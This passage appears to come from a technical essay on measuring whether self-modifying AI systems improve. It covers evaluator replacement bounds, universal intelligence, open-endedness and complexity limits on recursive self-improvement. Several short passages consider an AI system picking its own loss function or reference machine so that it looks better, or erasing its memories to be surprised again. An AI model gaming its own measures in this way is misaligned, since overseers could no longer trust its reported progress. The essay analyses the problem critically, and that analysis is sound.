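The guarantee for evaluators is simplest when the anchor is the only test. If the system measures each candidate's exact score on the anchor and replaces the current evaluator only with a higher-scoring one, the score can't fall. On an anchor with 100 equally weighted items, every replacement raises the number of correct verdicts by at least one, so there can be at most 100 replacements.

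Usually the system has only estimates. Let Q(e) be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of the true score. The system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate. The true score of the new evaluator is at most η below its own estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the old evaluator's, which in turn is at most η below the old evaluator's true score. So

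Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

For example, suppose η is 0.01 and the old evaluator has a true score of 0.80 and an estimate of 0.79. A challenger with a true score of 0.782 might have an estimate of 0.792, so the system would choose it even though it is worse.

The score can fall further when the anchor is not the only test. Reviewers on the baseline's fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers far more readily than human-written ones. To correct for this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new score weights accuracy on the anchor's good papers at one half, accuracy on its bad papers at one quarter, and the share of collected papers that the reviewer rejects at one quarter. The collection changes after each replacement, so the score changes too.

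Let δ be the largest amount by which any evaluator's score can shift when the collection changes. This is the drift. A new evaluator that scored at least Q(old) − 2η on the old measure must then score at least this much on the new one:

new score ≥ old score − 2η − δ.

If η is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, each change of evaluator may lose up to 0.04. Ten changes may lose up to 0.40, which would take an evaluator from 0.90 to 0.50. Such a run of losses would be very unlucky, but the bound only limits how much the system can lose. It doesn't rule out every replacement being a little worse than the last.

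More testing can reduce η. For an evaluator with a true score of 0.80, the cautious estimate is about 0.07 too low after 100 tests, and it takes about 4,300 tests to bring that gap down to 0.01. More testing doesn't reduce δ, because drift comes from changing the test. The collected papers count for a quarter of the score, so a drift of 0.02 means that no evaluator's rejection rate on the collection changes by more than 8 percentage points. If one evaluator rejected everything in the old collection and nothing in the new one, δ would be 0.25.

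We can use the same reasoning to tell when a rise in the reported score is real. If an evaluator's estimate is 0.85 and its predecessor's was 0.80, at most 0.04 of the rise can come from estimation error and drift, so the new evaluator is better by at least 0.01, even on the old measure. Over ten changes of test, drift alone could account for 0.20 of a reported rise. An observer who has saved the first and last evaluators can remove drift by scoring both on the same collection.

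This bound applies to evaluators but not to the paper writers, whose judge can change completely between epochs. A writer's score could vary widely depending on the judge. When the panel's four reviewers read the same 100 papers by the best Red Queen writer, one accepted 5% of them and another accepted 86%. With a drift of 0.81, the gap between those two rates, the bound would guarantee nothing useful.

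Iacob and colleagues note that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one limits them to the distinctions it already makes. Their AI reviewers can learn to match the anchor's accept and reject decisions, some of which were probably mistakes. In the blog post, Iacob and colleagues suggest keeping the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives, as they did with the collected papers.

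The resulting reviewer agreed with the anchor's decisions on 80% of hidden papers, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the baseline reviewer. But it accepted AI-written and human-written papers at about the same rate, roughly 30%, whereas the baseline reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written papers and between 64% and 86% of the AI-written ones. Judged only by the anchor, the newer reviewer is worse, but a journal receiving thousands of AI-written papers might well prefer it.

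## Whether any measure of ability is independent of goals

People who disagree about which AI reviewer is better may want different things from a reviewer. They could avoid this dispute by asking which system is more able in general, whatever anyone wants it to do. Learning faster or planning further ahead helps a system with most goals, including ones it hasn't adopted yet. If someone could measure general ability without favouring particular goals, an increase would count as improvement even for a system that keeps changing its goals.

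### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt at such a measure is in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). The paper condenses many expert definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turns that phrase into a formula. Hutter noted in his reply to Chalmers that intelligence has an upper bound on this measure.

In their setting an agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Rewards take the place of instructions, as food does in experiments on animals, because a tester can't assume that every machine understands language. The rewards also define the goal. In a chess environment, for example, the agent might earn a reward for each win. The universal intelligence of an agent is

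Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action given everything that has happened so far.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The environments may involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
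- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on which computer runs the program, and Legg and Hutter call that computer the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give more to the simpler ones. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should score well on average.

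Which of two agents scores higher can depend on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 a round for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1 a round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want a separate setting for how to weigh later rewards, so they cap total reward and require each environment to build the weighting into its rewards.

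An agent that acts at random scores very low on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below a program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, scores highest. Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would score, since human brains are specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning programs might score nearly as high.

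The program that gave up poker raised its average, but a system can't raise its universal intelligence by dropping a goal, because environments with that goal still count. Legg and Hutter therefore call the measure objective and say it doesn't depend on subjective criteria. But in the same list of its virtues, they concede that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank.

### How much the reference machine matters

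For most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of machine hardly matters. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator comes with it, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to an object's shortest description. An extra 100 bits makes little difference if that description has a million bits. But universal intelligence puts most of its weight on environments with short descriptions, where a few bits matter a lot.

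Suppose only two environments count, a maze and a card game. On one reference machine, the shortest description of the maze takes 1 bit and that of the card game takes 2. On another machine, the maze takes 2 bits and the card game takes 1.

| | Maze | Card game | Total with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Total with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Agent Y | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.475 |

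X leads on one machine and Y leads on the other, although neither agent has changed and no description's length has changed by more than 1 bit.

A large enough lead survives changes of this size. If no description changes by more than *c* bits, no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^*c*. X's total advantage could shrink by that factor while Y's grows by it, so X is certain to stay ahead if its advantage is more than 4^*c* times Y's. X's advantage in the maze is 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30, and Y's advantage in the card game is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. This ratio of 2 is too small to guarantee X's lead under a one-bit change, which requires a ratio above 4. An agent Z that scored 0.9 in the maze and 0.7 in the card game would have a ratio of 12 against Y and would stay ahead on both machines. If the machines could differ by 10 bits, the ratio would have to exceed a million to guarantee the lead.

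Eight years after the original paper, Hutter himself helped to show how bad this can get. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the measure as Υ_ξ, where ξ stands for the weights that come with a particular reference machine. Every computable environment has some positive weight, and all scores lie between 0 and 1. They write Ῡ_ξ for the highest score that any policy can reach under those weights. They then prove two results, among others:

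- For every computable policy π and every ε > 0, there are weights ξ′ such that Υ_ξ′(π) > Ῡ_ξ′ − ε.
- For every policy π that is optimal under ξ and every ε > 0, there are weights ξ′ such that Υ_ξ′(π) ≤ ε and Ῡ_ξ′ ≥ 1 − ε.

The first result is that any program, even one that does nothing, can come as close as you like to the maximum score. The second is that the best agent under one set of weights can score close to zero under another set, even though some other agent scores nearly 1 under that second set.

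The second proof builds an environment based on the supposedly best agent's first action. The environment gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent that starts with that action, and the maximum reward forever to any agent that starts with a different one. If this environment gets 99% of the weight and all the others share the remaining 1%, the supposedly best agent scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

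Leike and Hutter make a program that does nothing look highly intelligent by giving almost all the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent does something, and then never gives any reward again. With these weights, which they call "dogmatic", acting is only worthwhile when doing nothing is expected to bring almost no reward. AIXI can also do badly if it starts with dogmatic weights. When predicting the next bit in a sequence, it may stick to a method that is right one time in three, which is worse than guessing at random.

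Dominance doesn't provide a goal-independent measure either. Leike and Hutter show that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. At the first point where two versions of a system would act differently, an environment can reward the old version's action and punish every other action. This makes precise the earlier observation that someone can always write a task that only the old behaviour passes.

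Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and few people would choose a machine that rewards idleness. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one would still leave the standard to be justified. It would also allow some bad machines. With ε at 0.001, a dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Müller tried to find the natural machines by looking at how easily each machine simulates the others, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

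Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. The later theorems don't refute that, because they are about machines constructed to distort the measure. But nobody has proved it, and it isn't easy to check because no program can compute the measure exactly.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a policy as maximally intelligent when it is Bayes-optimal, which means that it would get the most reward on average if its environment were drawn at random according to the weights. With different weights, a different policy may be the most intelligent.

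Leike and Hutter find one demanding standard that doesn't depend on the reference machine. It requires an agent's average result to approach the best possible in every computable environment, given enough time. But an agent that meets it has to explore so much that it takes actions it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because it then does as well as any agent could from there.

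### Learning quickly

The computer scientist François Chollet thinks looking for an absolute scale is a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills, allowing for how hard it is to generalise to the new task. He doesn't count skill at a task known in advance as evidence of intelligence, since developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice.

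If two programs learn an unfamiliar game and both end up winning 80% of the time, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5,000, they are equally skilled at it. Chollet's measure of intelligence gives a higher score to the program that needed 50, as long as its developers hadn't built in more knowledge of the game.

No learner is quick at everything, so a system that learns some things quickly won't necessarily do well at whatever it decides to learn next. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, if all problems count the same. People find good short routes between a few points on a map almost effortlessly, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than someone who just goes to the farthest remaining point each time. They also can't really handle puzzles in four dimensions.

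Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so it makes sense to call someone fit, but the fittest person alive would not survive on the surface of Venus. Any measure needs a range of tasks, and he says the value of one range over another is "entirely subjective", but he chooses the tasks that people can do.

His proposal also specifies what a test may assume. Drawing on developmental psychology, he lists basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. A fair test should require nothing people have to learn, such as words or the meaning of an arrow. Someone must also decide how to count experience. If the 50 practice games took a week and the 5,000 took an hour, counting hours instead of games would reverse the result.

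Systems that modify themselves raise a further difficulty, because each version starts with what the previous one learned. The notes that helped Cloos and colleagues' agents on their island are an example. A note on how to get extra blocks is knowledge, so on Chollet's view it should make an agent more skilled but not more intelligent. A note on how to run a good experiment might help the agent learn anything faster, and he counts learning strategies as part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge also speeds up learning, so whether the agents became more intelligent or just better informed depends partly on where the observer draws it.

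In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems right. A gain in learning speed over a wide range of tasks would impress most observers, though they would still want to know which tasks.

### Reaching many goals

A simpler proposal is to count the goals a system can reach. Someone who changes her mind about what she wants is better off with a system that can reach many goals.

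The number of goals an agent can reach depends on how one divides them up. Suppose one robot can put a cube on any of 100 squares and do nothing else, while another can open a locked door, start a car and boil an egg. The cube robot can reach 100 goals to the other's three if each square is a separate goal, but only one if putting a cube somewhere is a single goal. A version of this problem arose with Pappalardo's agents, where it mattered a great deal whether a goal meant a certain number of objects or an exact layout. Counting avoids this decision only when a new version can reach every goal the old one could and at least one more, which is again the case of dominance.

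Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, have a more basic objection to defining intelligence by goals. They call the idea of a "universal goal" that covers all goals, as universal intelligence covers all environments, absurd, because whatever an agent does to serve some goals will work against other goals, as opening a door works against keeping it shut.

The conflict between goals is a good argument against an agent that pursues every goal at once, but a weaker one against a measure of ability, because an agent may be able either to open a door or to keep it shut, depending on its goal. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't need a universal goal either, because it places the agent in one environment at a time.

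Weinbaum and Veitas also object that definitions like Legg and Hutter's take for granted an agent with a clear boundary, an environment that exists independently of it, and a goal that makes some situations better than others. They argue that general intelligence begins earlier, when problems first take shape. They point out that babies learn to talk although nothing they say at first is clear. They propose the term "open-ended intelligence" for the gradual process by which agents, their worlds and their goals form together.

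Weinbaum and Veitas's account includes something the other measures leave out: working out which problems are worth solving, which itself takes intelligence. But they give no way to say that one such process is more intelligent than another, or that a system is more intelligent this year than last, so we can't use their account to tell whether a system has improved. They accept that the concept becomes harder to make concrete as one makes fewer assumptions, and they say that nobody will ever be able to speak of it clearly.

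### Open-endedness and its observer

Some researchers have tried to define endless progress without naming a goal. According to Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system is open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The system turns out a series of artifacts, which might be designs, game strategies or research papers. The observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error, or loss, in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. Then:

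- The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- The system is learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose that after reading 10 papers she predicts paper 20 with an error of 5 and paper 30 with an error of 8. The later work is further from what she knows, which is novelty. If she reads 5 more papers and her error on paper 20 falls to 3, the earlier papers have taught her something about the later ones, which is learnability.

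Novelty and learnability are both necessary. A television showing random static stops being novel once the viewer has learned that it is static. If someone keeps switching it to a random new channel, it may keep surprising the viewer, but past channels don't help predict the next, so it isn't learnable.

What counts as novel or learnable depends heavily on the observer. A mouse learns nothing from a series of aircraft designs, an engineering student may learn a lot, and an alien who knows everything about flight would find nothing new in them. A player who knew perfect strategy in the board game Go would never see anything novel in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. An average player would find it novel early on but at some point would no longer be able to learn from it.

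Hughes and colleagues respond to the objection that open-endedness is subjective by arguing that it becomes objective once someone fixes the observer. If the observers are people, for instance, an experimenter can measure how well they predict what the system will do. Someone must also fix the observer's loss function in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's products, invent more interesting ones and declare the system open-ended.

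They leave open whether all "reasonable" observers would agree. One suggestion is to call observers reasonable if their predictions eventually approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simple explanations. This definition again depends on the reference machine, which determines what counts as simple, but the choice of machine matters less here. Leike and Hutter explain that changing the machine changes the number of mistakes such a predictor makes about a deterministic computable sequence by at most a constant. They show that no such guarantee is possible for an agent that has to act. A predictor sees the next artifact whatever it expected, so it can correct itself, but an agent convinced that opening a door leads to disaster won't open it and so never learns what is behind it.

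Reasonable observers may reach this agreement too late for it to be useful. It also covers only how they predict, not what they want to predict. The loss function determines which features of an artifact matter, and two students who predict equally well may disagree about whether a paper's method or its typeface is worth predicting.

Hughes and colleagues also ask whether a system can be its own observer, which their definition allows. They call an observer inside the system a proxy observer if its feedback helps to improve the system, and they suggest that AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, observed itself by playing against its own strategies. Schaul, a co-author, keeps the observer outside the system in his own work.

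The requirement that the loss function be fixed without knowledge of the system is a problem for a system that can rewrite itself. AlphaGo meets the spirit of the requirement because it can't change the rules of Go. A system that could choose its own loss function would know a good deal about what it was going to produce and could pick a function that made its output look endlessly interesting. An agent in search of Gershman's pleasant surprises might also try to cheat by erasing its memories to be surprised again, but this wouldn't work. Forgetting makes later artifacts harder to predict, so the system would no longer be learnable.

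### Progress measured in bits

Even a system honestly judged to be open-ended may not have improved. A novelist could write a series whose plot grows ever more intricate, so that each volume surprises readers and helps them to follow the next, without becoming a better novelist. The main complaint in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) is that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring information that helps it to perform better.

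Their alternative starts from useful information. They study bandits, a simple kind of problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on hidden facts θ. They define the *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward ρ as

B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ,

where I(θ; A) is the mutual information, a measure of how much the choice of action has to depend on the hidden facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing at least in proportion to time. To go on improving there, an agent has to go on learning things that matter.

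Most textbook bandit problems fail this test. With 8 slot machines, 3 bits are enough to identify any machine, so the bit-equivalent never exceeds 3, but the agent may learn far more than that. If each machine always paid its own fixed amount, with infinitely many random decimal places, one pull would reveal infinitely many bits, but hardly any would help the agent choose a machine.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that passes, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. It works like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of the switches are worth turning on. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus some noise. An agent that knew a switch's value and turned it on only if that value was positive would gain about 0.083 per round from that switch on average.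 It would have to know about 12 switches to get a reward of 1 per round this way, and about 120 to get 10.

Standard learning methods fail here. Thompson sampling, which guesses the hidden values at random, weighted by the evidence so far, and acts on those guesses, would call for turning on infinitely many switches. An agent that considers only the first 100 switches avoids this problem but can never use more than 100 bits. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent succeeds if it considers more switches over time on a suitable schedule.

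In a variant of the problem, each reward is either 0 or 1, and a better total only raises the chance of a 1. This environment is also open-ended, although its average reward can never exceed 1. Someone who plotted the reward might conclude that progress was nearly over, even though the number of useful bits was still growing.

Bits are a better unit than points on an unexplained scale of intelligence, but the definition requires specifying in advance a reward function, a set of possible actions, and the designer's initial uncertainty about the hidden facts. If the designer already knows which switches are good, the agent has no useful bits left to acquire. If the system changes its reward function, what it has learned about the old switches might be worthless under the new function. Zhu and Van Roy's definition covers only bandits, and they name environments that change over time as a next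 step.

### Relative without being arbitrary

All of these proposals require someone to choose a reference machine, a range of tasks, an observer or a reward. Their results are relative to that choice, but they can still be facts rather than opinions. In the same way, a car may be doing 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road and 0 relative to the car beside it, and both speeds are facts.

In the same way, X beats Y by 0.50 to 0.35 when the maze has a weight of 1/2 and the card game has a weight of 1/4, and Y's supporters can check the sum. They may reply that the card game matters more, but because the weights are stated, both sides can see that they disagree about the weights and not about the agents.

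They may also find that they disagree about little. X beats Y whenever the maze has more weight than the card game, so observers who agree that it does don't need exact weights. Z, which scored 0.9 and 0.7, beats Y unless the card game has more than six times the weight of the maze. Most people who care about both tasks would rank Z above Y, even if they could never agree on how to rank X and Y.

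Legg and Hutter report that standard tests of human intelligence, when used correctly, all measure roughly the same thing, and that the scores help predict success in later studies. A person who does well on one kind of question tends to do well on others, so changing how much each kind counts seldom changes the results much. But this is a finding about people, and Chalmers warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Deep Blue could beat nearly everyone at chess but couldn't do anything else. For machines, researchers have to find out whether reasonable measures agree, and the answer may differ from one kind of machine to another.

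A measure of ability is suspect when the system being measured can choose it for the score it gives. By Leike and Hutter's theorem, a program could do nothing and still get a nearly perfect score by choosing a suitable reference machine. The score would be correct, but nobody else would have a reason to use that machine. If outsiders chose a range of measures before seeing any results, and the new version beat the old one on nearly all of them, the system's freedom to choose its own measure would no longer explain the gain.

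## What becomes of impossibility results when the measure moves

Some writers argue that a program that receives no information from outside can't improve itself at all. They cite theorems about the limits of computation, or arguments modelled on such theorems. A limit that holds on every measure would also apply to a system that chooses its own. If a limit holds on only one measure, a system can avoid it by adopting another, but it may lose a guarantee that depended on the old measure.

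### Programs that write their successors

Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement, which Yampolskiy reports, requires each version of a program to write the next and to be improved on by it with respect to the same goal G. It rests on a small model of computation:

- P(t) is the number that program P prints when it receives t as its input and has t steps to run. If P doesn't finish in time, P(t) is 0.
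- P has the goal G if, beyond some point, extra time never lowers its score and enough extra time always raises it.
- When a program receives the input −1, it prints another program, which is its successor.

One program improves on another with respect to G if both have the goal G and the first scores higher at some time limit. Mahoney adds a condition about longer time limits, which doesn't affect the argument below. The sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … must never end. This definition is weaker than the usual meaning of "recursive" because no program has to be better than its predecessor at writing successors.

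The goal G can be almost anything. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, restates the definition with the identity goal, under which a program's score is the number it prints. Suppose P₁ prints its time limit followed by one zero, P₂ prints it followed by two zeros, and so on. With 1,000 steps, P₁ prints 10,000 and P₂ prints 100,000. When a program receives −1, it prints the next program in the sequence. Each program scores ten times as high as the one before once the time limit is long enough for it to print all its zeros, and the sequence never ends.

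This sequence improves forever on a measure that the system did not choose and cannot change, yet nobody would call the later programs more able. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes an email in which Mahoney calls his own recursively self-improving program "rather trivial". A fixed measure makes the versions comparable, but it doesn't make the comparison meaningful. Reddy also mentions a more demanding goal, finding large prime numbers within the time limit. Adding zeros doesn't help with this goal, because no number that ends in zero is prime.

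### The bound on complexity

Mahoney also proved a limit on such sequences. It concerns their Kolmogorov complexity, K, here the length in bits of the shortest program that prints Pₙ:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + O(log n).

The proof amounts to a recipe for printing Pₙ. The recipe has three ingredients:

1. The shortest description of P₁, which takes K(P₁) bits.
2. The number n. Writing it in binary takes about log₂ n bits, and marking where it ends takes about as many again if each digit appears twice.
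3. Instructions to start with P₁, give the current program the input −1, replace it with whatever it prints, and do this n − 1 times. These instructions are the same for every n, so they take some constant number of bits, c.

The shortest program that prints Pₙ can't be longer than this recipe, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + 2 log₂ n + c.

If the shortest description of P₁ has a billion bits, a million rewrites can raise the complexity by only about 40 bits, plus the constant. Those 40 bits only specify which program in the sequence is meant.

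Yampolskiy gives the bound as O(log n), without K(P₁), and infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge. The shorter formula is correct when P₁ is fixed and n grows, because K(P₁) is then a constant. But readers could take it to mean that the millionth program contains only a few dozen bits, when it may contain everything P₁ contained.

The recipe does not use G. It works because each program computes the next without outside help, and it would still work if every program were worse than the one before. The bound therefore applies to self-modification of any kind, and a system that changes its goal does not change anything the proof relies on.

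### Self-chosen goals under the same bound

Mahoney's model keeps one goal throughout, but his derivation extends to goals that the system picks. Suppose each version prints a pair, consisting of the next program Pₙ and the next goal Gₙ, which is a short program that scores outputs. The recipe can carry the pair along in place of the program:

K(Pₙ, Gₙ) ≤ K(P₁, G₁) + 2 log₂ n + c.

The goal is part of the pair, so its complexity can't exceed this limit either, apart from another constant. The same reasoning applies to the complete list of goals up to step n, since the recipe can print each goal as it goes. A million self-chosen goals add about 40 bits in total to what was in the system at the start. The goals may still surprise people, just as the digits of π look patternless although a short program prints them all.

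This inference holds only for a closed system that makes no random choices. A program that tosses coins can add a bit with each toss. If it picks a random 1,000-digit number as its next target, it adds more than 3,000 bits, none of which carry information about the world.

The bound also applies to a closed system as a whole, but a part of the system can gain more. The complexity of an agent and its simulator together can't rise, but the agent receives information from the simulator, so the agent's notes can grow until they contain everything there is to know about the simulated world. Cloos and colleagues' agents, for example, learned that throwing a rock hard enough makes new blocks, a fact that came from the simulator's code.

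### Low complexity and high performance

The bound on complexity counts against self-improvement only if a better program must be more complex. Mahoney (2008), in a mailing-list post titled *Is there a model for RSI?*, listed among the arguments against recursive self-improvement the claim that a Turing machine can't output a machine more complex than itself. (Strictly, the output can be more complex by a small constant.) A Twitter user called Anton later supplied the missing premise. He defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world, and argued that a program that predicts more of the world must express more of the world's complexity. He concluded that no program can print a more intelligent one, since none can print a more complex one.

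In *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong rejects the premise, arguing that a successor may be both simpler and better than its maker. If computing time is ignored, a short program is enough to specify ideal reasoning from evidence. A reasoner that makes mistakes may need a much longer program, because the program has to specify exactly how it goes wrong in each case.

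A reader of the post illustrates this with a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred data points about the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates the curve. The second program needs less data and makes better predictions. Storing several megabytes of false data would increase a program's complexity even further and make its predictions worse.

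In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system can't raise its Kolmogorov complexity without a source of true randomness, but says it doesn't follow that the system can't improve itself. He imagines a program that simulates an evolutionary contest among 10⁴⁴ organisms, roughly one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. The winner might be extremely intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's. Adding random bits to a system, by contrast, raises its complexity without making it better at anything.

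A program can improve greatly at chess without exceeding the bound. A short program can play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, though it would take far too long to make its first move. A program could therefore progress from beginner level to the level of the strongest engine with almost no rise in complexity. That progress consists of finding good moves in the time available, and Kolmogorov complexity does not measure running time.

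Other readers of the post worked out a more charitable reading of Anton's argument. Suppose P₁ is the shortest program that predicts as well as it does. Any program that predicts better must be at least as long, and P₁ can't print one that is much longer. But people are unlikely to write the shortest possible program. If they write a million-bit program when 1,000 bits would predict equally well, its successors can use the other 999,000 bits to predict better.

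### Where complexity does set a limit

Some abilities do require complexity. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever finish, and no program can solve it for every program. A program might still solve it for all programs up to some length, and a short argument shows how long the solving program must be.

Suppose a solver with *k* bits can tell, for every program of up to N bits, whether it finishes. Someone could use it to build a second program that runs every program of up to N bits that finishes, then prints a number one larger than the largest number any of them prints. The second program has about *k* + 2 log₂ N bits, plus a constant. If that total were N or less, the second program would be among the programs it runs, so it would have to print a number larger than the one it prints. So *k* must be at least N − 2 log₂ N, minus a constant. A solver for all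 programs of up to a million bits must therefore have almost a million bits itself.

Combined with Mahoney's bound, this means that a closed system that starts with a million bits will never have a descendant that solves the halting problem for all programs of up to two million bits. A system can adopt that goal, but it will fail. If it switches to an easier goal, its reported success will go up, but the limit will not change.

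Yudkowsky warns against reading too much into the number, which is an upper bound. He would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states could solve the problem for every machine with up to 50. He also doubts that opening the system would help. Even if a light in the sky flashed the correct answers, only a system built to trust the light could use them, and it couldn't know that its trust was justified. He thinks theorems about closed systems show at most that a mind without senses could never solve certain extreme problems, such as finding the longest time that a Turing machine with 100 states can run before it stops.

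Another reader of the LessWrong post points to a proof that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be highly complex. On that measure, too, a closed system can't rise far above its starting point. But few people want a machine that can predict everything, and a system could improve on the measure they care about by predicting thrown balls, prices or protein shapes better than its predecessor did. The complexity argument is sound for measures on which a high score requires high complexity, but its proponents wrongly apply it to all measures.

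### Whether the old program could already do it

Yampolskiy also attempts a proof that doesn't mention complexity. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program R₁ can't solve a problem X.
2. Suppose that R₁ modifies its own code and then solves X.
3. The modification could count as part of solving X, so R₁ could solve X after all.
4. This contradicts the first assumption, so R₁ can't make a modification that allows it to solve X.

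Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the one it produces. Yudkowsky compares this to saying that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

The proof uses "can't" in two senses. If "R₁ can't solve X" covers everything R₁ might ever do, including rewriting itself, the first step assumes the conclusion. If it means only that R₁'s current code fails under certain conditions, the third step doesn't follow, because the modified program may succeed where the old one fails.

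Suppose the test allows an hour for each problem, and R₁ needs 100 minutes to solve X. R₁ could also spend ten hours writing a version of itself that solves such problems in 10 minutes. That successor would pass a test that R₁ fails, which is no contradiction, because R₁ can't finish the rewriting within the hour. If the rewriting took only half an hour, R₁ could rewrite itself and solve X in 40 minutes, so the conclusion of Yampolskiy's proof would hold, and R₁ could have solved X all along.

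Whether an impossibility result holds depends on the resources the measure allows. If the measure allows unlimited time, R₁ scores as well as any successor it can produce without outside help, because it could always produce that successor and let it do the work. A closed system therefore can't improve itself on this measure, though it can get worse, for example by deleting its own code. When time counts, the argument fails. R₁'s ten hours of rewriting have saved time overall by the seventh problem, since seven problems take the old code 700 minutes and R₁ 670, including the rewriting.

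Mahoney made a similar claim about evaluation, that an agent able to test a more intelligent agent reliably would already be that intelligent. This is false wherever checking an answer is easier than finding it. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 might have to try 22 smaller primes before getting to 83, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes a single multiplication. A weak program can therefore score a strong one on factoring. Yampolskiy is more convincing when he observes that nobody knows how to test *general* intelligence far above the tester's own level. A system that replaces a goal like factoring with one like "write profound essays" may lose the ability to recognise a better successor.

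Mahoney came to doubt that his own model captured self-improvement. Denis had told him that "rewriting itself" was an illusion, because a program and its data are not really different things. Denis's example was a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by keeping a list of moves still to be made. Someone who looked only at the list could describe it as a program that keeps changing. Mahoney agreed that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program that has a goal and scores higher when it has more time. For example, instead of a sequence of programs that print more and more zeros, a single program could use part of its time to generate P₁₀₀ and the rest to run it.

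He then proposed a stricter definition of recursive self-improvement. The process must use no information that was unavailable at the start, and the agents must know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test their own progress. Human education would not qualify, because the teacher and the student have different goals. His earlier post had also ruled out selection by an outside fitness function that the agent did not choose. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not meet these standards, because people supply its tests. A system that invents its own goals might. Mahoney asked how to express the idea formally. His condition excludes outside information, but it doesn't stop the system from choosing a trivial goal such as printing zeros.

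### Testing arbitrary programs

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, as distinct from what their code looks like. If some programs have a certain behavioral property and others don't, no program can examine an arbitrary program and always tell correctly whether it has that property. Yampolskiy uses "being very intelligent" as an example and sees the theorem as an obstacle to any system that searches among all possible programs for a better version of itself.

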